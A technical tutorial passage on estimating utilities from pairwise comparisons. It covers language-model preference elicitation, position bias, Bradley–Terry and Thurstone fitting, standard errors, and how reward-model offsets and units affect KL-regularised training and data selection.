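Mazeika and colleagues required their language models to answer "A" or "B", which forces a choice even from a model that has no preference. In such cases, GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, for example, it answered "A" regardless of which option came first. It consistently chose the money over the car at $10,000 and the car over the money at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models express indifference by always picking the same letter. They asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers, which gave the $3,000 and the car 50% each. Averaging made the fitted utilities better at predicting comparisons not used in the fitting.

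Averaging keeps the options in the right order but can shrink the differences between them. Suppose one option scores 1 more than another, and the first position in the question is worth 2 on the same scale. The better option then wins 95% of the time when it comes first (a total advantage of 3) and 27% of the time when it comes second (a disadvantage of 1). The average is 61%, which the Bradley–Terry model reads as a difference of 0.45. Sports statisticians have the same problem with home advantage, and they solve it by adding a term to the model:

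$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ wins})}{P(j \text{ wins})} = u_i - u_j + b \quad \text{when } i \text{ comes first.}$$

With this term, the two log-odds of 3 and −1 average to the correct difference of 1. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys models of this kind and gives position in a list of search results as another use for them. The term also suggests a different reading of the $3,000 and the car. GPT-4o may have had a mild preference between them that was weaker than its bias toward the letter "A".

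In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) also guarded against the effects of labels and wording. They gave the options random labels and asked about each pair in four wordings, with the options in both orders for each wording.

Developers have to repeat each question because a single answer can't show a frequency. Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how random a language model's output is). At a temperature of zero, a model would in principle give the same answer all ten times, so every frequency would be 0% or 100%. When the judges are people, developers usually ask more people instead of asking the same person again.

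Models sometimes refuse to choose. Suppose that in ten trials a model picks the first option four times, picks the second once and refuses five times. If the developers discard the refusals, the first option wins 80% of the time and its fitted utility is 1.39 higher than the second's. If they count each refusal as half a win for both options, the first option's win rate is 65% and its utility is 0.62 higher. Counting half-wins makes sense if the model refuses because it finds the options equally good, but discarding the refusals is better if a word in the question triggered its safety training.

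Chawla and colleagues observe that language models often decline to choose in difficult ethical cases and may say that they are picking at random. They therefore assume that with probability $\alpha$ the answer is a coin toss:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}.$$

This changes the ratios between utility differences as well as their unit. If one answer in five is a coin toss, no option can win more than 90% of the time. Choice frequencies of 80% and 70% then correspond to utility differences of 1.95 and 1.10, compared with 1.39 and 0.85 under the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The ratio between the two differences rises from 1.64 to 1.77.

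Developers can also let the judge call a tie, and Fang and colleagues list several models that give ties their own probability. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which compares synthetic voices for Indian languages, listeners could answer "Both Good" or "Both Bad". Either answer suggests that the two voices are about equally good, but which answer a listener picks also shows whether the voices are acceptable. Forced choices don't provide this information about a meaningful zero.

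### Choosing the pairs

Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes form 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs, so asking about every pair ten times would take over 1.2 million questions. Asking about every pair is more practical for a shorter list. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) wrote 144 scenarios of an AI system teaching in different ways and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 which it preferred. The scenarios form 10,296 pairs, and Autenrieth asked about each pair five times in each order, or 102,960 questions in total.

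Most projects need far fewer pairs. In *Subjective Annotation for a Frame Interpolation Benchmark* (Men, Hosu and colleagues, 2020), people judged video frames that 155 computer programs had generated for each of eight scenes. Asking about all 95,480 pairs was impractical, so the researchers paired each frame with six others at random. This left 3,720 pairs, under 4% of the total, with 20 votes collected on each. If every option has six opponents, the number of pairs grows in proportion to the number of options, so 500 outcomes need only 1,500 pairs.

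The model can score options that never met because they have opponents in common. How well this works depends on the *comparison graph*, which has a dot for each option and a line between any two options that a judge has compared. Shah and colleagues show that, apart from constants that depend on the model, the total squared error is at most

$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n\,\lambda_2},$$

where $\lambda_2$ is a number computed from the graph (the second-smallest eigenvalue of its scaled Laplacian matrix). It is small when only a few lines hold the graph together. When each option has a few opponents spread evenly over the whole list, the bound grows with $d^2\sigma^2/n$, just as it does when the judge compares every pair. For two groups of options with every pair compared inside each group but only one pair between them, it grows with $d^3\sigma^2/n$. The reason is that a single pair has to determine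 how far apart the groups are. If the judge has compared that pair ten times and picked the same option eight times, the distance between the groups has a standard error of about 0.8, however many questions the developers ask within each group.

Mazeika and colleagues choose most of their pairs during data collection, using what they have already learned:

1. They pair the outcomes at random so that each has the same number of opponents, put these pairs to the model and fit a Thurstone model to the answers.
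2. For every remaining pair, they compute the difference between the two fitted means and the number of comparisons that the two outcomes have had so far.
3. They keep the pairs that are in the lowest $P$ percent for the difference and also in the lowest $Q$ percent for the number of comparisons. If too few pairs qualify, they raise both percentages.
4. They draw a batch at random from these pairs and fill any gaps with other random pairs.
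5. They put the batch to the model, refit the utilities to all the answers, and return to step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

They report that this predicts the model's preferences more accurately than asking about the same number of random pairs. Close pairs are more informative because the outcome is harder to guess. An answer about a pair with choice probability $p$ contributes $p(1-p)$ to the Fisher information, which determines how precisely the data can estimate the difference between the two options' scores. This is 0.25 at 50%, 0.16 at 80% and only about 0.01 at 99%, so a 99% pair needs about 25 times as many answers as a 50% pair for the same precision. If the statistical model used to fit the scores is wrong, the choice of pairs can also shift the scores themselves.

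As an optional last step, researchers can add some of the fitted model's predictions to the data and fit the model again. They do this for pairs that have no answers, where the model gives one option a very high probability of being preferred. Developers who need the sizes of the differences in utility should skip this step, because a prediction contains no new evidence. If they count each prediction as a certain win, the second fit will also push the utilities further apart.

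### Fitting the Bradley–Terry model

Suppose the developers of the repair agent have three drafts, A, B and C, of a notice to customers about the outage. A judge compares each pair ten times and picks A over B 8 times, B over C 7 times, and A over C 9 times.

Write $w_{ij}$ for the number of times $i$ beat $j$, $n_{ij}$ for the number of times they met, and $p_{ij} = 1/(1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)})$ for the probability that $i$ wins. If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the single answers. Its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is

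$$\ell(u) = \sum_{i<j}\big[\,w_{ij}\ln p_{ij} + w_{ji}\ln(1-p_{ij})\,\big].$$

The maximum-likelihood scores are those that make $\ell$ as large as possible. When $u_i$ rises, $\ln p_{ij}$ rises at the rate $1-p_{ij}$ and $\ln(1-p_{ij})$ falls at the rate $p_{ij}$, so

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_i} = \sum_j \big[\,w_{ij}(1-p_{ij}) - w_{ji}\,p_{ij}\,\big] = \sum_j \big(w_{ij} - n_{ij}\,p_{ij}\big).$$

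At the maximum this is zero for every option. The resulting conditions, which statisticians call the score equations, require that each option's actual number of wins equals the number that the model predicts. Draft A won 17 comparisons, B won 9 and C won 4, which gives

$$10\,p_{AB} + 10\,p_{AC} = 17, \qquad 10\,(1-p_{AB}) + 10\,p_{BC} = 9, \qquad 10\,(1-p_{AC}) + 10\,(1-p_{BC}) = 4.$$

The third equation follows from the other two because the wins must add up to 30. That leaves two equations for two differences.

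A computer can solve them by repeated substitution. With $\gamma_i = e^{u_i}$ and $W_i$ for the number of wins, the equations become

$$\gamma_i = \frac{W_i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)}.$$

We start with $\gamma = 1$ for all three drafts and insert the current values on the right to get new ones on the left. The first round gives 1.7, 0.9 and 0.4, and the second gives 1.97, 0.78 and 0.32. After more rounds, $\gamma_A$ settles at 3.96 times $\gamma_B$, and $\gamma_B$ at 2.32 times $\gamma_C$. Taking logarithms,

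$$u_A - u_B \approx 1.38, \qquad u_B - u_C \approx 0.84,$$

and the predicted probabilities are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.90, the same as the observed ones to two decimals. Developers can also use ordinary software for logistic regression. As Fang and colleagues point out, the model is a logistic regression in which each comparison has the value +1 for one option, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest.

The fit is so good because the data nearly satisfy the Bradley–Terry model, under which the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. In the judge's answers, that product is 4 × 2.33 = 9.33, and the observed odds of A over C are 9.

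Suppose instead that the judge had picked A over B 10 times, B over C 9 times and A over C only 7 times. The drafts would again have 17, 9 and 4 wins, so the score equations, the scores and the predictions would be the same. But every prediction would be off by 20 percentage points. When the judge compares all pairs equally often, the scores and the maximum of $\ell$ depend only on each draft's number of wins. The developers therefore have to compare predicted and observed percentages pair by pair to notice the bad fit.

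### Normal noise, equal and unequal

In a Thurstone model with the same variance $\sigma^2$ for every option,

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right).$$

If we choose the unit so that $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 1$, the original thirty answers give $\mu_A-\mu_B \approx 0.82$ and $\mu_B-\mu_C \approx 0.50$, with predicted probabilities of 0.79, 0.69 and 0.91. These differences are smaller than the Bradley–Terry ones because the unit is different, but their ratio is 1.62, close to the Bradley–Terry ratio of 1.64. Thirty answers are too few to tell which model is better. The choice of model matters more for lopsided pairs. With logistic noise, the one-cent difference came out 17 times as large as the difference between the two careers, but with normal noise it would be 12 times as large.

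Mazeika and colleagues use a version in which each option has its own variance, so $\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}$ replaces $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. For 500 outcomes, this model has 998 free numbers (500 means and 500 variances, less the arbitrary zero and unit), while the version with equal variances has 499. For the three drafts, it would have four free numbers but only three percentages to fit, so many different sets of means would fit equally well. The list needs at least four options to have as many percentages as free numbers.

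When variances are unequal, the same difference in means can produce different choice frequencies. Suppose three options have means of 2, 1 and 0, and the first has a variance of 4 while the other two have variances of 0.1. The first option beats the second 69% of the time and the second beats the third 99% of the time, although both differences are 1. The first option beats the third only 84% of the time, so it does worse against the third than the second does, despite having the highest mean. This affects how we should test such a model for transitivity. The option with the higher mean still wins more than half of the time.

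Fitting a separate variance for each option is useful when some descriptions are vague. A judge who answers at random whenever a certain option comes up will pick it about half the time against everything. If all variances are equal, the fit has to put that option near the middle of the scale. Separate variances allow the fit to give the option a large variance instead, but then the data hardly determine its mean. If the standard deviation of the noise in a comparison is 10, moving the mean from 0 to 2 raises the choice frequency against an option at 0 only from 50% to 58%. An agent that receives only the means would treat this option's place on the scale as certain, so developers should pass on the uncertainty as well. Developers also can't tell from the variance alone whether the judge wavers, the description is ambiguous, or several judges disagree.

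### Zero, unit and options that always win

Developers have to choose the zero point themselves. They can make the scores add up to zero, which gives the drafts 1.20, −0.18 and −1.02, or set one option's score to zero, which gives 2.22, 0.84 and 0.

The noise in a judge's answers determines the unit of the fitted utilities, so a careful judge gets larger differences between options than a careless judge with the same preferences. Temperature has a similar effect on a language model. If the model answers with a single word, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds between "A" and "B", and therefore every utility difference. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities fitted at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99, but correlation doesn't depend on the unit, so the differences may still have changed size.

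The unit also matters when developers compare a model before and after training. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fitted a Thurstone model to language models' choices among 500 items. They then averaged $|2P-1|$ over pairs of items, where $P$ is the fitted probability of choosing one item over the other. This measure is 0% if every choice is a coin toss and 100% if every choice is certain. It fell from 65% to an average of 33% for Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-14B when they trained the model on synthetic documents to give it an unusual behaviour. They interpret the drop as damage to the consistency of the model's preferences. The items may also have become closer in value to the model, and comparisons alone can't separate the two explanations.

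If the comparison graph splits into groups with no comparisons between them, each group has its own arbitrary zero, just as each prompt has its own offset in a reward model. Even a connected graph doesn't guarantee a solution. Fang and colleagues cite a theorem by Lester Ford (1957) that finite and unique maximum-likelihood scores exist exactly when the record of comparisons is *strongly connected*, meaning that however we divide the options into two groups, some option in each group has beaten some option in the other at least once.

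An option that always wins violates this condition. Suppose draft A had won all 20 of its comparisons. With a lead of 5 over both other drafts, the probability of these 20 wins would be 87%. With a lead of 10 it would be 99.9%, and every further increase would raise it a little more. The likelihood therefore has no maximum, and the software returns whatever large number it had reached when it stopped. Groups of options can cause the same problem. If five disasters on a list of 500 outcomes lose every comparison with the other 495, the fitted distance between the two groups is infinite, even if the comparisons determine the distances within each group well.

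A common remedy is a prior, an assumption about which scores are plausible before any data come in. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$ for each score, the developers maximise

$$\ell(u) - \sum_i \frac{u_i^2}{2\tau^2},$$

which always has a finite solution. The second term penalises extreme scores, and Fang and colleagues note that such a penalty (known as ridge regularisation) works whatever the outcomes of the comparisons.

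The fitted difference then depends partly on the prior. If one option beats another ten times out of ten, a normal prior on their difference gives a difference of 1.6 if its standard deviation is 1, and 3.3 if it is 3. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, studied a related remedy that perturbs the data by a small amount $\varepsilon$, and found in numerical studies that the ranking was robust to the choice of $\varepsilon$. This is reassuring for developers who only need the order. Those who need the sizes of the differences should report results for several priors, or state only what the data support. For example, ten wins out of ten show with 95% confidence that the difference is at least about 1.05, but they set no upper limit.

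Developers can also add an option that falls between the two, such as $3,000 between $100 and a car. For two options whose true difference is 4.6 (a choice frequency of 99%), splitting the same number of questions between two steps of 2.3 roughly halves the variance of the estimate and makes an unbroken run of wins less likely.

### Standard errors

For a single pair, the standard error of the difference is approximately

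$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}.$$

Ten answers with a choice frequency of 80% give a standard error of $1/\sqrt{1.6} \approx 0.79$. The estimated difference is 1.39, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 2.9, or choice frequencies from 46% to 95%. The developers would need 625 answers to bring the standard error down to 0.1.

Fitting all the answers jointly lowers the standard error of $u_A-u_B$ from 0.79 to 0.67, because the answers about draft C also contain information about A and B. The standard error of $u_B-u_C$ is 0.61. The estimates are 1.38 for $u_A-u_B$ and 0.84 for $u_B-u_C$. The gap between them is 0.54, with a standard error of 1.04, so the thirty answers don't show that A is further above B than B is above C. If the percentages stayed the same, the developers would need about 150 answers per pair for the gap to reach two standard errors.

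Developers get the standard errors for a longer list by fixing the zero and inverting the Fisher information matrix, which combines the terms $n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$ from all pairs. Earlier theory often assumed that no choice probability comes close to 0 or 1. In *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, Bong and Rinaldo (2021) dropped that assumption and used this matrix to derive when a solution exists and how large its error can be, for any choice of pairs.

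The alternative is the bootstrap, in which developers repeatedly sample a new dataset of the same size from their own, with replacement, and refit the scores each time. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* used 500 such draws and counted one voice as better than another only if its whole 95% interval lay above the other's. For small datasets the bootstrap also needs a prior. If the developers redraw the ten answers for each pair of drafts, A will win all 20 of its comparisons in about 4% of the draws, and without a prior its score in those draws will be infinite.

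Both methods can make the scores look more precise than they are. If each person judged many pairs, the developers should resample people, keeping each person's answers together, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. With a language model, resampling the ten answers to the same question shows how much the scores depend on random sampling, but not on the wording. Adaptive sampling adds another complication because, as Fang and colleagues note, the usual theory assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the utilities. Developers can test the effect by repeatedly simulating answers from the fitted model, running the whole procedure on them, and measuring how much the scores vary.

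### Predicting held-out comparisons

A scale with hundreds of free numbers can fit its own data well by chance, so developers should test it on pairs that they left out of the fit entirely. If they leave out only one of ten answers about a pair, the other nine make it easy to predict. Chawla and colleagues randomly divided the pairs into five groups and predicted the answers in each group from a fit to the other four.

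The most common measure is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs for which the scale predicts the right winner. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used a held-out accuracy of 0.85 as a sanity check, and all 28 fitted scales passed. This check was suitable because the main experiment only needed to separate outcomes in the top third of each scale from those in the bottom third. Autenrieth's fitted utilities agreed with GPT-5.1's choices on 92.79% of pairs. Accuracy depends on how hard the pairs are. Some of Autenrieth's scenarios follow a principle of good teaching and others violate it, and pairs with one of each are probably easy to predict. Close pairs lower the accuracy of even a perfect scale, because with ten answers the observed winner depends partly on chance.

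Accuracy also depends only on the order of the scores. To test the sizes of the differences between scores, developers need a measure that uses the predicted probabilities, such as the average log-likelihood of the held-out answers. The table shows this average for a pair in which the judge picks the better option 80% of the time. Higher (less negative) values are better.

| Predicted probability | Difference in scores | Right winner | Average log-likelihood per answer |
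|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | Yes | −0.64 |
| 80% | 1.39 | Yes | −0.50 |
| 99% | 4.60 | Yes | −0.93 |

All three predictions are equally accurate, but the correct probability has the best log-likelihood. Shah and colleagues used log-likelihood to choose the noise level in their Thurstone model. Chawla and colleagues used the squared error of the predicted probabilities, which also penalises overconfident and underconfident scales.

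These measures are less sensitive to errors in large differences. If the judge picks an option 99% of the time, a scale that predicts 99.9% has a difference of 6.9 instead of 4.6, which is 50% too large. Yet its log-likelihood is only 0.014 lower per answer, and its squared error is less than 0.0001 higher. Developers who rely on large differences can check them by fitting the scale separately to two halves of the answers and comparing the results. If an option leads by 4.6 in one half and by 6.9 in the other, an agent should not take a gamble that is only worthwhile at 6.9.

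## Scoring new outputs with a reward model

A reward model computes a score from the text itself, so it can score a fourth draft of the outage notice that nobody has compared with anything. The scores for the first three drafts don't help with the new one.

### From a list of scores to a function

After the underlying language model has processed a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, its last layer contains a vector $h(x,y)$ of a few thousand numbers, from which it would normally predict the next word. The *scalar head*, the small layer that developers attach, is a single list of weights $w$ that turns this vector into the score:

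$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y).$$

Training adjusts $w$ and usually the rest of the network. Similar responses tend to have similar vectors and therefore similar scores, so the model can give a sensible score to a response that nobody has compared with others.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences. If $y^+$ is the chosen response in a pair and $y^-$ the rejected one, it minimises the average over all pairs of

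$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

which is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood with its sign reversed. If the chosen response leads by 1, the loss is 0.31, and if it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31. A fixed list with one free score per option is the special case in which every option has its own entry in the vector and shares nothing with the others.

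Reward models depend on sharing network weights across responses because they have so little data about each one. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts preference datasets with Chatbot Arena, where people's votes rank whole chatbots. The Arena had 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so the average chatbot took part in over 26,000. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, which gives $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses. Estimating $N$ separate scores from random pairs takes a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as $N \log N$. With one comparison per response, the comparison graph consists of isolated pairs, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of the winner's lead is infinite in every pair. A reward model can do better only because the same weights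 have to fit all the pairs.

Sun and colleagues prove that if the true reward is a smooth function of the text's vector, the predictions of such a network approach the true choice probabilities, and with them the true reward differences, as the number of comparisons $n$ grows. But the guaranteed rate is very slow. The main factor in their bound shrinks like $n^{-s/(s+d)}$, where $d$ is the length of the vector and $s$ measures smoothness. With $d = 2000$ and $s = 2$, a thousand times as much data reduces this factor by less than 1%, so the theorem doesn't give a practical estimate of how many comparisons the method needs.

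The proof also suggests comparing responses of similar quality, because the sizes of large differences are hard to estimate. But responses can be too similar. When the researchers paired the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, the resulting reward models often failed to pick better answers.

### When the order is enough

Picking the best of several drafts requires only their order. Sun and colleagues conclude that the Bradley–Terry loss is one choice among several, and that a reward model needs only *order consistency*. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the true rewards of two responses and $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$ are the learned ones, this means

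$$(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)(r_1 - r_2) > 0.$$

Any increasing function of the true reward satisfies the condition. Developers can't directly check whether a reward model meets it, because they have only labels from annotators who make mistakes. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators are right more often when the true difference is larger, and prove that a model which agrees with nearly all the labels also gets much of the true order right. But their bound is better than chance only if the model agrees with more than about 98% of the labels, so the case for dropping Bradley–Terry has to come mainly from experiments.

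Their alternative is to train an ordinary classifier to predict, from one response at a time, whether that response won its comparison (label 1) or lost it (label 0). The score is the predicted log-odds of winning. This works with any off-the-shelf classifier, including decision trees, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss needs a model that can process two responses and subtract their scores.

The classifier can preserve the order of the responses to one prompt, but it changes the sizes of the differences between them. Suppose that half the rivals for a prompt have a true reward of 0 and the other half have 4. Responses with true rewards of 2, 4 and 6 then win 50%, 74% and 94% of the time, so their log-odds are 0, 1.05 and 2.74. The equal gaps of 2 in true reward become gaps of 1.05 and 1.69 in log-odds. The scores also depend on the rivals, so extra copies of a strong rival in the training data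 would lower every other response's score.

Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in over 12,000 runs with six language models and two of Anthropic's datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They used an existing reward model to label the preferences and added errors to its labels at rates from 5% to 38%. For each test prompt, they took the response that each newly trained reward model scored highest out of 500 and judged it by the existing model's score. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the error rate rose, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

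These results support using classifiers to choose among answers to one prompt when the labels are noisy. They don't extend to uses that depend on the size of the differences between scores, because applying an increasing function to all the scores would not have changed the results.

### Graded labels

Annotators can often say how much better one response is than another. HelpSteer2, a public dataset of human judgments, has labels from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) describes three common ways to add this information to the Bradley–Terry loss. The difference in scores is $\Delta = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$.

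For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a *margin* $m$ from the score difference $\Delta$, which made the loss $-\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$. It tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better". When $\Delta = 1$, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 2.13 with a margin of 3, so training keeps widening the gap between two responses when the annotator rated one significantly better.

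A second method multiplies the loss by 3, 2 or 1, depending on the strength of the preference. This gives strong preferences more influence on training but sets no target for the difference between the two outputs' scores. The third method replaces each label with a probability, for example 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% for the four levels. For a single pair, the loss is then smallest at a difference of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 or 0.62. The difference for "significantly better" is almost five times the difference for "negligibly better", but only because 95% and 65% were the probabilities chosen.

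Afsharrad and colleagues estimate these sizes from the data instead. Their method, *ordinal regression*, divides the line of possible score differences into intervals, one for each label, and learns the boundaries together with the reward model. With seven labels there are six boundaries, which can be symmetric around zero: $\pm\zeta_1$, $\pm\zeta_2$ and $\pm\zeta_3$. If the annotator's noise is logistic, the probability of the label "+2" is

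$$P(+2) = \sigma(\zeta_3 - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_2 - \Delta).$$

Suppose the boundaries are at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and one response scores 2 points higher than the other. The model then predicts "+3" with 27% probability, "+2" with 35%, "+1" with 20%, "0" with 11% and a negative label with 8%. Training adjusts the scores and the boundaries to make the observed labels as probable as possible. If annotators use "slightly better" differently, the boundaries reflect a mixture of their uses.

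The training data may not determine the unit of the scale. If every difference in the data already lies in the right interval, multiplying all scores and boundaries by 2 lowers the loss, and multiplying them by 4 lowers it further. No finite values then minimize the loss, just as no finite score was best for the draft that won every comparison. Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty on large boundaries, so the strength of that penalty partly determines the unit.

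The researchers trained three language models on each of two datasets and tested the resulting reward models on two benchmarks. The ordinal model with symmetric boundaries had the highest average in 7 of the 12 comparisons. With Llama-3.1-8B trained on HelpSteer2, it averaged 84.3% on RewardBench, compared with 80.2% for the best older method. With Mistral-7B, scaling the loss beat it on RewardBench for both datasets. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the ordinal model predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. When the researchers kept the older reward models and fitted only the boundaries, the best figures were 16.1% and 48.7%. The differences between the ordinal model's scores therefore contain some information about preference strength, but they are a rough guide to any single pair.

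Afsharrad and colleagues also report that when the ordinal model scored the worse response higher, the average gap between the two scores was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. These gaps aren't directly comparable, because the two models' scores have different units and the penalty may have shrunk all of the ordinal model's scores. To show that the ordinal model's mistakes are milder, one would have to divide each model's average gap on the pairs it gets wrong by its typical gap on the pairs it gets right.

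### The prompt offset

None of these losses for pairs can determine the prompt offset. If we add any function $c(x)$ of the prompt to the scores of all responses to it, the difference within a pair becomes

$$\big[r(x,y^+) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y^-) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-).$$

As Zhao points out, every predicted preference stays the same, and so does the loss.

Suppose a reward model gives scores of 2.0 and 1.0 to two answers to a medical question, and 0.5 and −0.5 to two poems written for another prompt. A developer who wants the two highest-scoring responses keeps both medical answers. Adding 2 to both poems' scores raises them to 2.5 and 1.5. The higher-scoring response to each prompt still wins 73% of the time, so the scores fit the training data exactly as well as before, but the top two responses are now one poem and one medical answer.

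The network still gives a score to every response, so each prompt ends up with a definite offset. This offset depends on the starting weights, the order of the training data and what the network has learned from other prompts. To determine it from evidence, developers need data that connect the prompts.

One way to make scores comparable across prompts is to train the reward model on comparisons between responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues drew both responses in each pair at random from the whole dataset, and the resulting reward models picked better answers than those trained on pairs from one prompt. The benefit was large when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality, but it disappeared when the best of ten responses was paired with the worst. The gain thus seems to come from greater differences within the pairs rather than from better offsets (the constants added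 to all scores for a prompt), which can't affect the choice among 500 answers to one prompt. The annotator was also a reward model. If it had learned only from pairs within prompts, its labels would reflect its own arbitrary offsets. Human annotators would need a criterion that applies to both prompts, such as how well each response does what its user asked for.

Another way is to label responses one at a time. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that outputs a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The chosen response beats the rejected one with probability

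$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sum_{s} p(s \mid x, y^+) \sum_{t < s} p(t \mid x, y^-),$$

where $s$ and $t$ are the possible ratings of the two responses. For example, if the chosen response has probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% for the ratings 1, 2 and 3, and the rejected response has 30%, 50% and 20%, the chosen one gets the higher rating with probability $0.3 \cdot 0.3 + 0.6 \cdot 0.8 = 0.57$.

Training on preferences alone would push chosen responses towards the top of the scale and rejected ones towards the bottom, whatever their absolute quality. The method therefore also uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad", and training moves each response's probability into the matching part of the scale. A good response that loses to a better one can then keep a high rating. The labels raised the average score on three benchmarks by only 0.3 to 1.0 points, depending on the size of the model. But those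 benchmarks compare responses to the same prompt, so they aren't suited to measuring the benefit of a common zero.

### Offset and unit in training

Developers most often use a reward model to train another language model. They usually add a penalty because, as Lambert notes, the reward is at best a proxy for what they want. Without the penalty, the language model can move towards odd responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

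The penalty is a *KL divergence*, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to a response, *KL-regularised training* maximises

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \cdot \text{KL}, \qquad \text{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

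averaged over prompts. The coefficient $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the reference.

Zhao derives the best possible $\pi$ for a single prompt. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y \mid x)$ to zero gives

$$r(x,y) - \beta\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + 1\big) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi$ and choosing $\lambda$ correctly leads to

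$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

Adding $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to a prompt $x$ multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so the factor cancels. The prompt offset doesn't change the best policy because the language model generates only the response, not the prompt.

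The unit doesn't cancel. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the formula gives

$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \; e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}.$$

A reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer by 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, at $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference model writes the better of two answers 1% of the time and the worse one 99% of the time, and the gap between them is 1, the best policy writes the better answer 2.7% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99.6% at $\beta = 0.1$.

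Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ that worked with one reward model may be far too weak or too strong for the next. For a Bradley–Terry reward model, the unit of reward depends on the annotators' noise, and it can also grow during training if the network learns to predict its training labels with near certainty. Developers can check the unit by fitting $a$ in $\sigma(a\Delta)$ on held-out pairs. If annotators prefer the higher-scoring response in only 73% of pairs with a lead of 2, although $\sigma(2)$ is 88%, then $a$ is about 0.5. Halving the scores makes a lead of 1 correspond to 73% again.

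The relative sizes of the gaps between rewards also matter, which limits the argument that a reward model needs only order consistency. If three responses are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ gives them probabilities of 4%, 11% and 84%. If the rewards are 0, 1 and 100, the order is the same, but the best policy almost always chooses the third response.

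Some training methods rescale the rewards before using them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in its original form, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. This cancels the reward model's unit, but it also removes information about how much each prompt matters. Two responses that differ by 0.1 get the same training signal as two that differ by 10. Developers who have collected dollar amounts to compare improvements across prompts would lose that comparison if they used this method.

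### Choosing responses from many prompts

Developers also use reward models to select training data, for example the best 30% of all the responses to thousands of prompts. This decision depends on the prompt offsets, which ordinary benchmarks ignore. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, propose a test for it. They start from $N$ responses that people have already rated, keep the fraction $q$ with the highest reward-model scores, and compute the average human rating of the $K = qN$ responses they kept:

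$$U_q = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{kept}} u_i.$$

They also report within-prompt accuracy, the share of pairs from the same prompt in which the reward model gives the higher-rated response the higher score. Changing the prompt offsets can change $U_q$ but not this accuracy.

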